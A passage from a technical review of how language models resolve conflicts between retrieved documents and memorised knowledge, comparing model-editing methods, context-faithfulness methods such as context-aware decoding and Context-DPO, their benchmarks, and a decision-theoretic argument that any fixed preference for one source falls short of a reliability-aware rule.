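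In-context editing leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, for example by starting with "Imagine that John Ternus is the CEO of Apple". The weights still encode Tim Cook as CEO, so this method deliberately creates a context-memory conflict and relies on the model to follow the context. It amounts to RAG with a single passage that the developer has already judged to be true. TruthX and other factuality methods made Llama 2 less likely to accept this kind of edit.

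### Giving the new answer

Editing papers usually report success rates close to 100%. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, in which the edits are false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After a single edit to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the figures were 98.9% and 88.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, both were about 50%.

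Checking only that the new answer is more probable than the old one is a weak test of an edit, because the model may still write something else. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly from three ordinary question sets, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% under the tests that editing papers use. Two methods that store edits in added components lowered the average, while ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

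Two features of the usual tests explain most of the difference. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model each correct token before asking for the next, so an early mistake can't lead to further ones. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. With ROME on Llama-3-8b, letting the output run until the model stopped by itself lowered the score from 78.3% to 55.6%. Some of the extra text was repetition, such as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" written several times, so part of this loss reflects the model's failure to stop rather than a failed edit.

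Repeated editing did much more damage. After 1,000 edits made one after another, ROME and MEMIT gave the new answer to at most 0.2% of the questions. A form of fine-tuning, which trains part of the model on the new answers, averaged 40.5% over three models. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but that includes fine-tuning, and the average without it is about 3%. MEMIT, which is designed for batches, did best when it made all the edits at once, but no method tested in batches reached 30% on 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b.

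### Spillover to other facts

CounterFact also contains questions about similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same after an edit. GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one on 83.0% of these questions before editing and 78.9% after a ROME edit, but only 10.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the figure fell from 83.5% to 73.7%, a modest drop for so many edits.

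These losses also grow when edits are made one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that performance on neighboring facts declined continuously with both ROME and MEMIT, though MEMIT erased just over a third as many of its own earlier edits as ROME did. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the average score for preserving unrelated answers was 21.3% after 1,000 successive edits. One method, GRACE, preserved all of them but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

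An edited model can fail completely and still pass the standard tests of editing. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell to chance, while the measured success of the edits stayed at 100%.

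### Consequences of an edit

Changing one fact usually changes others. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" changes too. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE* to test such consequences. Each question combines two to four facts, and the researchers edited at least one of them. They kept only questions whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall.

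After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall every fact needed for a question in 84.6% of cases, but it correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that combined these facts. Before editing, it had given the original answers to 40.5% of them. With MEMIT, it answered 7.0%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised ROME's score to 19.9%. On a second set, built from real changes such as new heads of government, ROME inserted every fact successfully, but the model correctly answered only 0.3% of the combined questions, or 11.3% with step-by-step reasoning. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code an answer instead of integrating the fact with the rest of the model's knowledge.

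Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince as the brother's sibling, give the same answer when asked about Prince by his full name, and still name Prince's mother correctly. Even when the researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before, weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. In-context editing beat ROME by 29 percentage points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX.

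This advantage may not carry over to ordinary retrieved text, because the in-context prompts began with "Imagine that", which cues the model to suppose something false. Cohen and colleagues also examined cases where LLaMA failed. With in-context editing, it declined to answer in 71% of these cases and gave its old answer in 11%. With ROME, it declined in 45% and gave its old answer in 20.5%, and most of the other failures were wrong names or unrelated text.

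In-context editing also depends on finding the right fact to put in the prompt. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *STRUEDIT*, compared both approaches on MQuAKE questions. In one condition, they supplied only the edits that a question needed. In the other, they used all the edits in the dataset, so the in-context methods had to search for the relevant ones. These are the average accuracies for Llama-2-7B-chat:

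| Method | Location of the new facts | Only the needed edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Weights | 23.9% | 2.5% |
| MEMIT | Weights | 16.3% | 3.2% |
| IKE | Prompt | 65.2% | 7.3% |
| MeLLo | Prompt, one step at a time | 39.9% | 14.1% |

MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed alongside MQuAKE, works much like a small RAG system. The model splits a question into steps and answers each from memory. For each answer, it retrieves the most similar stored edit and replaces the answer if the edit contradicts it. STRUEDIT goes further, discarding every name the model remembers and looking up replacements in a database. It reached 79.1% with all the edits. Both methods assume that the stored facts are true. That is reasonable for edits that a developer has checked, but it would be a fixed rule in favor of context if the facts came from the web.

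### Text before the question

Most editing tests ask about the new fact in an otherwise empty prompt. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, put a sentence in front of it. In one of their examples, an edit makes Michael Jordan a professional soccer player, and the sentence is "He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent." An edit counted as successful only if the model's continuation contained the new answer and not the old one. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before editing, after 1,000 MEMIT edits, and after 1,000 edits with CoRE, the researchers' own variant of MEMIT:

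| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Names something linked to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

A sentence that merely named the old answer cut MEMIT's success by almost half. Similarly, Kortukov and colleagues found that models kept a wrong answer more often when the passage mentioned it. The scoring may exaggerate the effect, since a continuation that called Jordan a soccer player who once played basketball would count as a failure. Success fell further when the sentence came from the user rather than the model's own text.

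CoRE reduces the loss by computing each edit with several openings and penalizing differences between the internal states they produce. Other methods add new facts from whole passages, and *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that such an edit can depend on the text that came before the fact during editing. The model may then fail to recall the fact when a user asks a short question.

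None of the sentences about basketball contradicts the edit, because a soccer player may well have played basketball at school. *SAKE* (2025) comes closer to testing a real conflict. One of its prompts casts doubt on the new answer, and another suggests that the old answer is correct. In-context edits were particularly vulnerable to such prompts.

Both studies count it as a success when the model keeps the edited answer. This is sensible if the edit is true and the preceding text is misleading or irrelevant. But a method could get a perfect score by making the model keep the edited answer whatever it reads later, including a page that correctly reports the next change. The tests can't distinguish a model that ignores distractions from one that also ignores corrections. To do so, they would need some cases in which the edit is out of date and the document is right.

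### Trust in documents about other facts

Editing can also change how a model treats documents about unedited facts. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it before and after on 174 other facts that the original model knew well. For each fact, he compared the log-probability of a passage's answer with that of the remembered answer. A large gap in either direction means the model strongly favors one source.

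After editing, the gaps varied less from case to case, and their size became a poorer guide to whether the model had chosen the right source. For a system that answers only when the gap is large enough, the error rate averaged over all possible cut-offs rose by 10.2 percentage points after MEMIT edits and by 10.7 after edits with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Random weight changes about as large as the LoRA edits raised it by 0.5 points. LoRA shifted the typical case towards the model's memory, while MEMIT shifted it towards the passage.

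Anand then gave the model three retrieved documents for each question: a correct one, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after editing with MEMIT and 47.1% with LoRA. This was a stress test, since ordinary searches seldom return documents that conflict this much.

The paper's title adds that the damage comes "without costing it accuracy", but this holds only for the MMLU score of the LoRA version. That version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.8 to 29.0. Random damage that raised perplexity to 26.0 increased the average error by 8.8 points, close to LoRA's 10.7, so general damage might explain much of the LoRA result. The evidence from MEMIT is stronger because its perplexity rose only to 11.5 and its MMLU score fell by just over two points. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the size of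 the effect varied threefold between runs when Anand changed only the order of the edits.

### Where an edit is enough

Model editing is one-sided in that it changes a single stored answer, without favoring memory or context in general. The model still chooses between the two as it did before, though Anand's results suggest that many edits can make it choose worse. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) objects that ROME and MEMIT need the right answer before they can compute an edit, while a RAG system usually has to resolve a conflict without knowing which answer is right. A permanent change to the weights also can't adapt to conflicts that differ from one question to the next.

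Defenders of editing can reply that some models never receive documents. If a model runs on a device without a search tool and always gives the wrong birthplace for some historical figure, a policy for trusting documents would not help. Correcting the weights fixes the error without using space in every prompt.

The evidence supports editing a model to correct facts if the corrections are few and the facts are stable. One edit does little harm to neighboring facts. The developer would still have to check that the model gives the new answer in ordinary use, and might need separate edits for the reverse question and for anything that follows from the fact. A chief executive's name is a poor candidate because each new chief executive would require another edit. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8b in five successive batches of only 20 facts each, the first batch worked well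 initially, but the model's accuracy on it dropped sharply as later batches were added.

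## Trials of context-faithfulness methods

Unlike model editing, which replaces stored answers one at a time, context-faithfulness methods make a model generally more likely to follow the document in its prompt. In the Apple example, such a method would make Claude Fable 5 more likely to answer "John Ternus" in July as well as in October. Researchers have tried to do this by changing how the model chooses each token, training the model, modifying individual layers and rewording the prompt.

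### Context-aware decoding

The best-known of these methods, context-aware decoding (CAD), needs no training. One example in *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) is a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered "Two", which was right when its training text ended.

CAD runs the model twice for every token, once with the document and once without, and combines the two sets of logits:

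score = (1 + α) · (logit with context) − α · (logit without context)

The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Here is an invented example with α = 0.5:

| | Context answer | Memory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the document | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Logit without the document | 0 | 3.0 |
| CAD score | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The memory answer's score is 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.1. The context answer's share of the two answers' combined probability rises from 40% to 71%, and with α = 1 it would reach 90%. The document had already moved the gap between the two logits by 2.6 in favor of the context answer, and CAD adds half of that movement again. The result is the same whether the document is true or false. Shi and colleagues write of overriding prior knowledge with "reliable and trusted information", but something other than the formula has to establish that the information is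 reliable.

The CAD tests on NQ-Swap, the set of questions with substituted names, used α = 1. LLaMA-30B gave the substituted name in 9.6% of cases with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. Its accuracy on the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. Those passages contradict the model's memory less often, so CAD probably helped the model use the text in general, not only when the text conflicted with its memory. The effect was much smaller in FLAN-T5, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version gained four points on the altered passages and lost three on the originals.

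### When the document and the memory agree

CAD can make a model answer wrongly even when its memory and the passage both support the right answer. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered Michael Gambon both without a passage and with one that named him. With CAD, it answered Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

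To see how this can happen, suppose Gambon has a logit of 5 both with and without the passage. The passage also mentions Harris, the first actor, which raises his logit from 2 to 4. With α = 1, Gambon scores 10 − 5 = 5 and Harris scores 8 − 2 = 6. Gambon has the higher logit both with and without the passage, but Harris gets the higher score because CAD favors the answer whose logit the passage raised most.

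*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets α separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document. This divergence is the mean distance of the two probability distributions from their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. When the document hardly changes the prediction, α is therefore close to 0 and AdaCAD makes little adjustment.

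In the example with logits of 2.0 and 2.4 and no other candidates, the divergence is about 0.14. Using that value as α raises the context answer's share from 40% to only 49%, so the memory answer stays narrowly ahead. For summaries, Wang and colleagues keep α at 0.3 or higher, because summaries tend to open with generic words that the model would predict with or without the document.

These are their results for Llama 3 8B, with CAD at α = 1:

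| Questions | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (substituted names) | 47.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 36.0% | 45.5% |
| Trivia | 85.7% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| HotpotQA (several steps) | 51.4% | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| Questions about tables | 52.2% | 26.6% | 53.0% |

CAD gained 30 points where every passage contradicted the original answer but lost 45 on ordinary trivia. AdaCAD kept half of the gain and avoided nearly all of the loss. However, it sets α using a divergence that measures only how much a document changes the model's predictions, so a false document that changes them as much as a true one gets the same α.

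Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) reported similar results for CAD in *SFAD*. On Qwen3-14B, CAD doubled the running time and lowered accuracy on all three question sets, including from 53.9% to 41.4% on trivia. AdaCAD raised the trivia score to 82.1% in the same test. Wang and colleagues had seen small losses on trivia in the models they studied, so the exact figures call for some caution.

CAD and AdaCAD also need the full set of logits. Tao and Agrawal could not run such methods on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface did not supply the full set.

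### Training on pairs of answers

Bi and colleagues change the weights instead. Context-DPO applies direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. They build the pairs from Wikidata in four steps:

1. **Pick true facts.** Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, and its head of state is Charles III.
2. **Falsify them.** Moore becomes a citizen of the United States, whose head of state becomes Željko Komšić.
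3. **Write the passage.** GPT-4 writes a text around each true fact, and software then swaps in the false names.
4. **Write two answers.** The "faithful" answer reasons from the passage to Komšić. The "stubborn" one reasons from the true facts to Charles III.

Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log[p(F) / p₀(F)] − β · log[p(S) / p₀(S)] )

F and S are the faithful and stubborn answers, p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls when F gains probability relative to S, so in this example the model learns to prefer the false answer to the true one.

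Bi and colleagues tested the trained models on ConFiQA, a benchmark they built in the same way, which has three parts of 6,000 questions each. On questions with a single falsified fact, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama-2-7B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B. The paper's headline gains of 35% to 280% are relative. The 280% figure is for Qwen2-7B, whose average over the three parts rose from about 19% to 63%.

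Ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone barely changed these scores, and Bi and colleagues conclude that the model learns from the comparison between two answers. That conclusion depends on the training set-up. When Huang and colleagues tested both approaches on Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning scored lower than Context-DPO on the single-fact part (78.0% against 81.8%) but higher on the other two parts.

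The trained models' TruthfulQA scores stayed stable, but the questions came without a document, so the scores don't show whether the models would rely on their own knowledge when a retrieved document is false. Bi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not extensively validated the method in typical retrieval systems.

### Switching off layers

Huang and colleagues developed ParamMute, which turns off some of a model's feed-forward layers. For each layer, they measured the share of neurons active while Llama 3 8B wrote an answer. In a band of middle-to-late layers, the share was higher when the answer contradicted an accurate passage than when it agreed with one. They set the output of the eight layers with the largest difference to zero.

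The paper tests whether these layers contribute to the unfaithful answers by gradually suppressing the layers. Those answers became less probable as the suppression increased. The effect on faithful answers is less clear, because the paper describes it once as a possible improvement and once as slight harm.

ParamMute then trains the weakened model to give the right answer from the document and to make that answer more probable with the document than without it, by at least a set margin. A model can meet the second goal partly by getting worse at answering from memory, and this seems to have happened. After training, the model's perplexity on the right answers was extremely high when it had no document, which is a drawback in any system whose retriever sometimes returns nothing useful.

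The separate contribution of switching off layers is small. These are averages over the six question sets that Huang and colleagues assembled:

| Version | Context answers | Memory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full ParamMute | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Training without suppression | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression without the added training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Full method, but with random feed-forward layers | 67.7% | 7.2% |

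Either half of the method alone gives most of the benefit. Suppressing random layers instead of the chosen eight lowers the share of context answers by only two points once training has repaired the damage, which is weak support for the idea that the chosen eight have a special role. Suppressing ten or more layers sharply reduced context answers, so some of these layers evidently have other functions.

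Ma and colleagues found a related pattern without switching anything off. They read each layer's intermediate predictions on 500 questions with conflicts. In 282 cases, the right answer was the top candidate at some layer but not in the final output. Their method, CoRect, picks the token that the document supports most strongly and finds the feed-forward layers that suppress it. It then cancels only the suppressing part of each layer's output. This is more precise than silencing a layer, but the method still takes its target from the document.

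### Asking what the document thinks

Prompting is the easiest way to make a model follow its context. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes opinion-based prompts, which present the document as a narrator's statement and ask for the narrator's view. For the Apple headline, such a prompt might say that a reporter wrote "John Ternus is new CEO of Apple" and ask who runs Apple in the reporter's opinion.

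This removes the conflict by changing the question. What a reporter wrote in April doesn't change, so "John Ternus" is still a true answer to the new question in July. But the software can mislead the user if it then shows the name without the attribution.

Results vary widely between models and studies. Bi and colleagues combined the opinion format with an instruction to follow the text. On single falsified facts, this raised the share of Qwen2-7B's answers that followed the context from 24% to 58%, but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 36% to 33%. Huang and colleagues measured 66% for Llama 3 8B with the same kind of prompt, so the details of the set-up seem to matter a lot.

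### Accurate passages and falsified ones

Huang and colleagues also tested several methods on passages that nobody had altered. Their benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, keeps questions on which the model has a stable but wrong belief and the passage is accurate. Set beside their results on ConFiQA's single falsified facts, the figures for Llama 3 8B look very different:

| Method | Context answers, accurate passages | Memory answers, accurate passages | Context answers, falsified passages |
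|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 10.9% | 26.2% |
| Opinion and instruction prompt | 55.6% | 7.9% | 66.2% |
| COIECD | 62.8% | 10.3% | 71.7% |
| Context-DPO | 65.6% | 7.0% | 81.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8% | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| ParamMute | 69.5% | 6.2% | 81.2% |

COIECD is a decoding method that uses changes in entropy to judge whether there is a conflict, then adjusts a contrast like CAD's accordingly.

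Context-DPO gained 56 points on falsified passages and two on accurate ones. The prompt gained 40 points on falsified passages and lost eight on accurate ones. Both did worse on accurate passages partly because the unmodified model gave its memory answer only 11% of the time there, which left less to correct. That rate is still well above the 2% that Kortukov and colleagues found with real passages, perhaps because Huang and colleagues had discarded guesses that are easily changed. About a quarter of the unmodified model's answers seem to have matched neither source, and making a model rely more on the document doesn't necessarily help if it has misread it.

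### Fewer memory answers, more misreadings

Zhang and colleagues looked at what kinds of mistakes remain when a method pushes a model toward its document. They used two sets of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer, and compared each wrong answer with the one the model gave without a passage:

- **Over-confidence error:** the two answers are identical, so the researchers conclude that the model ignored the passage.
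- **Incorrect-match error:** the answers differ, and the new one appears in the passage but is wrong.

Everything else counts as "other". In the Super Bowl example, the right answer was Coldplay and the answer from memory was Beyoncé. Repeating "Beyoncé" would be an over-confidence error, and naming the other guest, Bruno Mars, would be an incorrect match.

In these tests, the substituted, false answer counts as correct, so a model that believes the false passage makes no error. An incorrect match means that the model picked the wrong item from the passage. The paper, which warns of "blind acceptance of flawed contexts", describes incorrect matches as cases in which misleading context deceived the model, but the scoring doesn't support that description.

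These are the error rates for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the two sets:

| Method | Over-confidence | Incorrect match | Other | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 6.2% | 10.2% | 31.3% |
| Opinion-based prompt | 9.1% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 28.1% |
| CAD | 9.8% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 28.1% |
| COIECD | 6.5% | 19.0% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| FaithfulRAG | 8.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

The paper's most striking figures come from COIECD, which reduced over-confidence by 8.6 points but increased incorrect matches by 12.8 and made the model worse overall. CAD and the opinion-based prompt also reduced memory errors and increased misreadings, but their total errors fell by about three points.

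Some of that trade is almost automatic, because a model that can't find the answer in a passage may fall back on its memory, and if a method prevents this, the same failure produces a wrong name from the passage instead. With COIECD, at least three points were new errors. The Dumbledore example suggests how such errors may arise in methods that contrast two runs, since the contrast favors any name the passage has made more likely, including names that aren't the answer.

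The same weakness appears when the names in the passages are not falsified. On the original passages, CAD lowered the model's accuracy from 84.0% to 81.9% on one set and from 95.2% to 91.1% on the other.

FaithfulRAG, the researchers' own method, uses a sequence of prompts. The model first writes down what it knows about the question. Software then finds the parts of the document most similar to these statements, and the model reasons from those parts, returning to the full text if they are not enough. This lowered both kinds of error, and accuracy on the original passages rose by more than a point. Pointing a model to the right part of the document may therefore help more than weakening its memory, though answers were still scored against the falsified passages.

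### Full marks for a false answer

In one worked example in *FaithfulRAG*, the question is what is likely to happen to a planet that spins faster after a meteorite hits it. The fabricated passage claims that the planet's gravity grows stronger. The model had listed the conservation of angular momentum among the relevant facts but still gave the passage's answer, which the paper presents as a success. Faster rotation actually shortens the planet's days and doesn't strengthen its gravity.

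A benchmark that rewards answers matching a falsified context gives its best score to a model that always repeats the context. On single falsified facts in ConFiQA, Llama-2-7B gave the context answer 61.5% of the time and GPT-4o only 12.1%. GPT-4o ranked last, even though it gave the true answer in 56.7% of cases, more than any other model tested. It would have ranked first if the benchmark had scored true answers. Bi and colleagues interpret the ranking as a sign of poor alignment that gets worse as models advance.

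Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) build the same standard into training in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the answer in a passage with another name, then reward the model if its response contains only the substituted answer and penalize it equally if the response contains the original. With a passage like the one in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in the First World War, they would reward "Taiwan" and penalize the true country. They call a model trustworthy if it answers from the context rather than from memory, so this training makes a model more trustworthy by their definition.

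False passages help researchers measure which source a model used. If a passage agrees with what the model learned in training, researchers can't tell from the answer whether it came from the passage or from memory. Substituting a different name in the passage makes the source clear. Problems start when researchers treat this measurement as a score to maximize, or train models on it.

CoFaithfulQA avoids rewarding false answers, because it tests only cases in which the passage is accurate and the model's answer from memory is wrong. But a model that follows every document would get a perfect score, so this benchmark can't detect over-reliance on retrieved text either.

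### Tasks in which the document decides

Some tasks, most clearly summarizing, require the model to follow the document. Shi and colleagues give the example of a news report about the death of an Irish actor called Lally. With ordinary decoding, the summary gave his age as 82, which the report didn't mention. With CAD, the summary kept to what the report said. On news summaries by LLaMA-30B, CAD raised an automatic score for factual consistency with the article from 76.8 to 87.8. Chen and colleagues found that CAD also raised a similar score for dialogue summaries by a newer model, Qwen3-14B, from 59.8 to 83.2, although it had made the same model worse at answering questions.

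Contracts are similar. If a lease sets a notice period of 45 days and most leases set 30, a tenant who asks about it needs the answer 45. With private records, such as a company's customer files, the model usually has no useful memory because the records were never in its training text. In both cases the question is about what the document says, so a faithful answer is also true.

This defence covers only questions about what a document contains, and a small change of wording can take a question outside it. Suppose a patient's chart gives a daily dose of 300 mg of olanzapine, ten times the figure on the original page that Wu and colleagues used in ClashEval. The correct answer to "What dose does the chart give?" is 300 mg. But to answer "What dose should I give this patient?" properly, a model has to detect that the number is far too high, and a method that suppresses memory makes that less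 likely.

Developers can turn CAD on for the first question and off for the second if their software can distinguish them. Context-DPO and the training in ParamMute change the weights, so they affect the answers to both. That suits a model that only summarizes or reads contracts, but a general assistant may get both questions about the same chart.

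## Why a fixed preference for one source fails

When a user asks what dose a patient should get, CAD and Context-DPO move the answer toward the chart, whether the error is in the chart or in the model's memory. In October 2026, Pham Van and Tran used decision theory to work out the loss from such a policy. They call a policy fixed if it does not depend on the context reliability, π, which is the share of cases in which the context is right in the setting where the system runs. π might be 0.98 for carefully checked hospital records and 0.4 for anonymous forum posts.

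### When to answer at all

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. If the system's best candidate has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

This is positive only if q is more than 50%, so below that the system does better to abstain. The result is a case of Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces to 1957. To apply it, a system needs a probability for each candidate. Knowing that "Ternus" is more likely than "Cook" is not enough, because both could be below 50%.

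Models don't necessarily follow this rule by default. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B had no instructions on when to abstain and tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. Under the scoring above, the answers it gave with 39% to 50% confidence would lose points on average.

### Every fixed rule is a straight line

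Let S(1) be a rule's average score on questions where the context is right, and S(0) its average where the context is wrong. A setting with reliability π mixes the two kinds of question in the proportions π and 1 − π, so the rule's overall score is

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

As long as S(1) and S(0) stay the same from one setting to the next, this is a straight line in π.

Suppose following the context scores 0.7 when the context is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, while following memory scores 0.2 either way. (The context scores aren't 1 and −1 because the model sometimes misreads the text or abstains.) If π is the probability that the context is right, following the context has an expected score of 1.3π − 0.6. This exceeds 0.2 when π is above about 0.62, so the system should follow the context above that threshold and memory below it.

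Following the context on a random half of the questions doesn't help. The resulting line passes through the point where the other two cross and lies below the better of them everywhere else.

A more careful rule can help. Suppose a third rule looks for warning signs in each document, such as an old date, and scores 0.5 when the context is right and 0.1 when it is wrong:

| Rule | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
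|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the context | −0.47 | 0.05 | **0.57** |
| Follow memory | **0.20** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Check for warning signs | 0.14 | **0.30** | 0.46 |

The third rule is the best of the three when π is between about 0.25 and 0.78. It treats each question differently, but it is still fixed in the sense used here, because it would treat the same question and document the same way whatever the value of π. AdaCAD is fixed for the same reason, although it recalculates its weight at every token.

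*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off by combining Llama 3 8B's predictions with and without a document, giving the document a constant weight. At a weight of 0, which leaves only memory, the model answered 92% of questions correctly when its memory was right and the document was false, and 2% when its memory was wrong and the document was true. At a weight of 0.75, the figures were 18% and 71%. Ordinary decoding corresponds to a weight of 1, and CAD and AdaCAD use weights above 1.

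### The best score for someone who knows π

A developer who knows π can pick the rule that scores best at that value, so the resulting score at each π is the highest of all the lines. In the example, as π increases, this score stays flat at 0.2, then rises gently along the third rule's line, then steeply along the context line.

This edge is convex, meaning that it only bends upward. On any straight line, the score halfway between two settings is the average of the scores at those settings. The best available score at each setting is at least as high as that line's, so the best score halfway between them can't exceed the average of the best scores at the two settings. No fixed rule scores above the edge, since the edge is the highest of all the lines at each point.

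The mathematics is standard. Schniter's lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* (2002) state it in terms of losses, which inverts the graph. Each rule's risk is linear, and the lowest attainable risk is concave. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2000) had already shown how to build a hybrid classifier that does at least as well as the best available one under any conditions. Pham Van and Tran describe their own propositions as short consequences of Bayes' rule, and their contribution is to apply them to knowledge conflicts and test them.

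The theorem proves only that a fixed rule can't beat the edge, not how far below it a given rule falls. If every document had a sign that reliably showed whether it was true, a fixed rule that used the sign would be optimal at every π. A company whose documents are right 95–99% of the time may lose nothing by always following them. For questions about what a document says, π is 1, so a context-faithfulness method is the correct choice.

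### Prior odds and evidence

In a conflict, at most one of the two answers is right. If E is everything the system can observe about the case, Bayes' rule gives

P(context right | E) / P(memory right | E) = [P(context right) / P(memory right)] × [P(E | context right) / P(E | memory right)]

These probabilities apply only to conflicts. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend on the setting. The second measures the evidence by how much more probable the observations are if the context is right than if memory is right.

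The prior odds are related to π but differ from it, because many correct documents agree with memory and so cause no conflict. Suppose documents are right 75% of the time, memory is right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then only the document is right in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of cases, and only memory is right in 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so the prior odds are 3:1 for the context.

Now suppose the model gives the same answer from memory every time it is asked, and that such consistency is six times as common in conflicts where memory is right as in those where the context is right. Combining the 3:1 odds for the context with this 6:1 ratio for memory gives 2:1 odds for memory.

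Both sources may be wrong, so memory being the more likely of the two isn't enough reason to answer. If both are wrong in 30% of cases like this one, the remaining 70% splits two to one in favor of memory, which is then right only 47% of the time. Answering from memory would score −0.07 on average, so the system should abstain. It should answer from memory only if the chance that both are wrong is below 25%.

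When documents are more reliable, the same evidence favors the context. If 90% of documents are right (π = 0.9), the prior odds become 9:1, and the consistent memory answer reduces them only to 3:2. The question, the document and the model are the same in both cases, so a rule that ignores π can't give both results.

### A measure of disagreement has no direction

This argument also applies to AdaCAD, even though AdaCAD adjusts to the size of the conflict. Wang and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence as its weight partly because it is symmetric, meaning that swapping the predictions with and without the document does not change it.

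In the invented Apple example, the headline cuts the probability of Cook from 73% to 12%. The divergence is about 0.30 both in July, when Cook is right, and in October, when Ternus is right, so AdaCAD pushes toward Ternus equally hard in both months. If the predictions were swapped, so that the model remembered Ternus and the page favored Cook, the divergence would be the same and AdaCAD would push toward Cook.

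Symmetry alone doesn't prove that the divergence is useless for choosing a source. A model might have sharper predictions about facts it knows well, so that false documents about those facts shift its predictions unusually far. A large divergence would then suggest that memory is right. Pham Van and Tran's proof also needs the premise that, among conflicts, the size of the divergence is statistically independent of which source is right. This premise has to be tested on data, but if it holds, no rule based on the divergence can beat the best rule that ignores it.

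### One question with four contexts

To test these predictions, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. The context comes from Wikidata, which is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. Each question has four versions:

- **Right:** the original facts.
- **Missing:** a link on the path to the answer is gone.
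- **Wrong:** the link leads to a false answer. For "Who is the writer of The Double Helix?", it leads to Vladimir Lenin.
- **Competing:** the true and false links are both present.

The model's closed-book answer is the same in all four versions, so any difference in a method's score comes from the context. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 675 questions, as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones:

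| Method | Right | Missing | Wrong | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
| FaithfulRAG | 60.9 | 25.2 | −66.4 | 37.2 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 |
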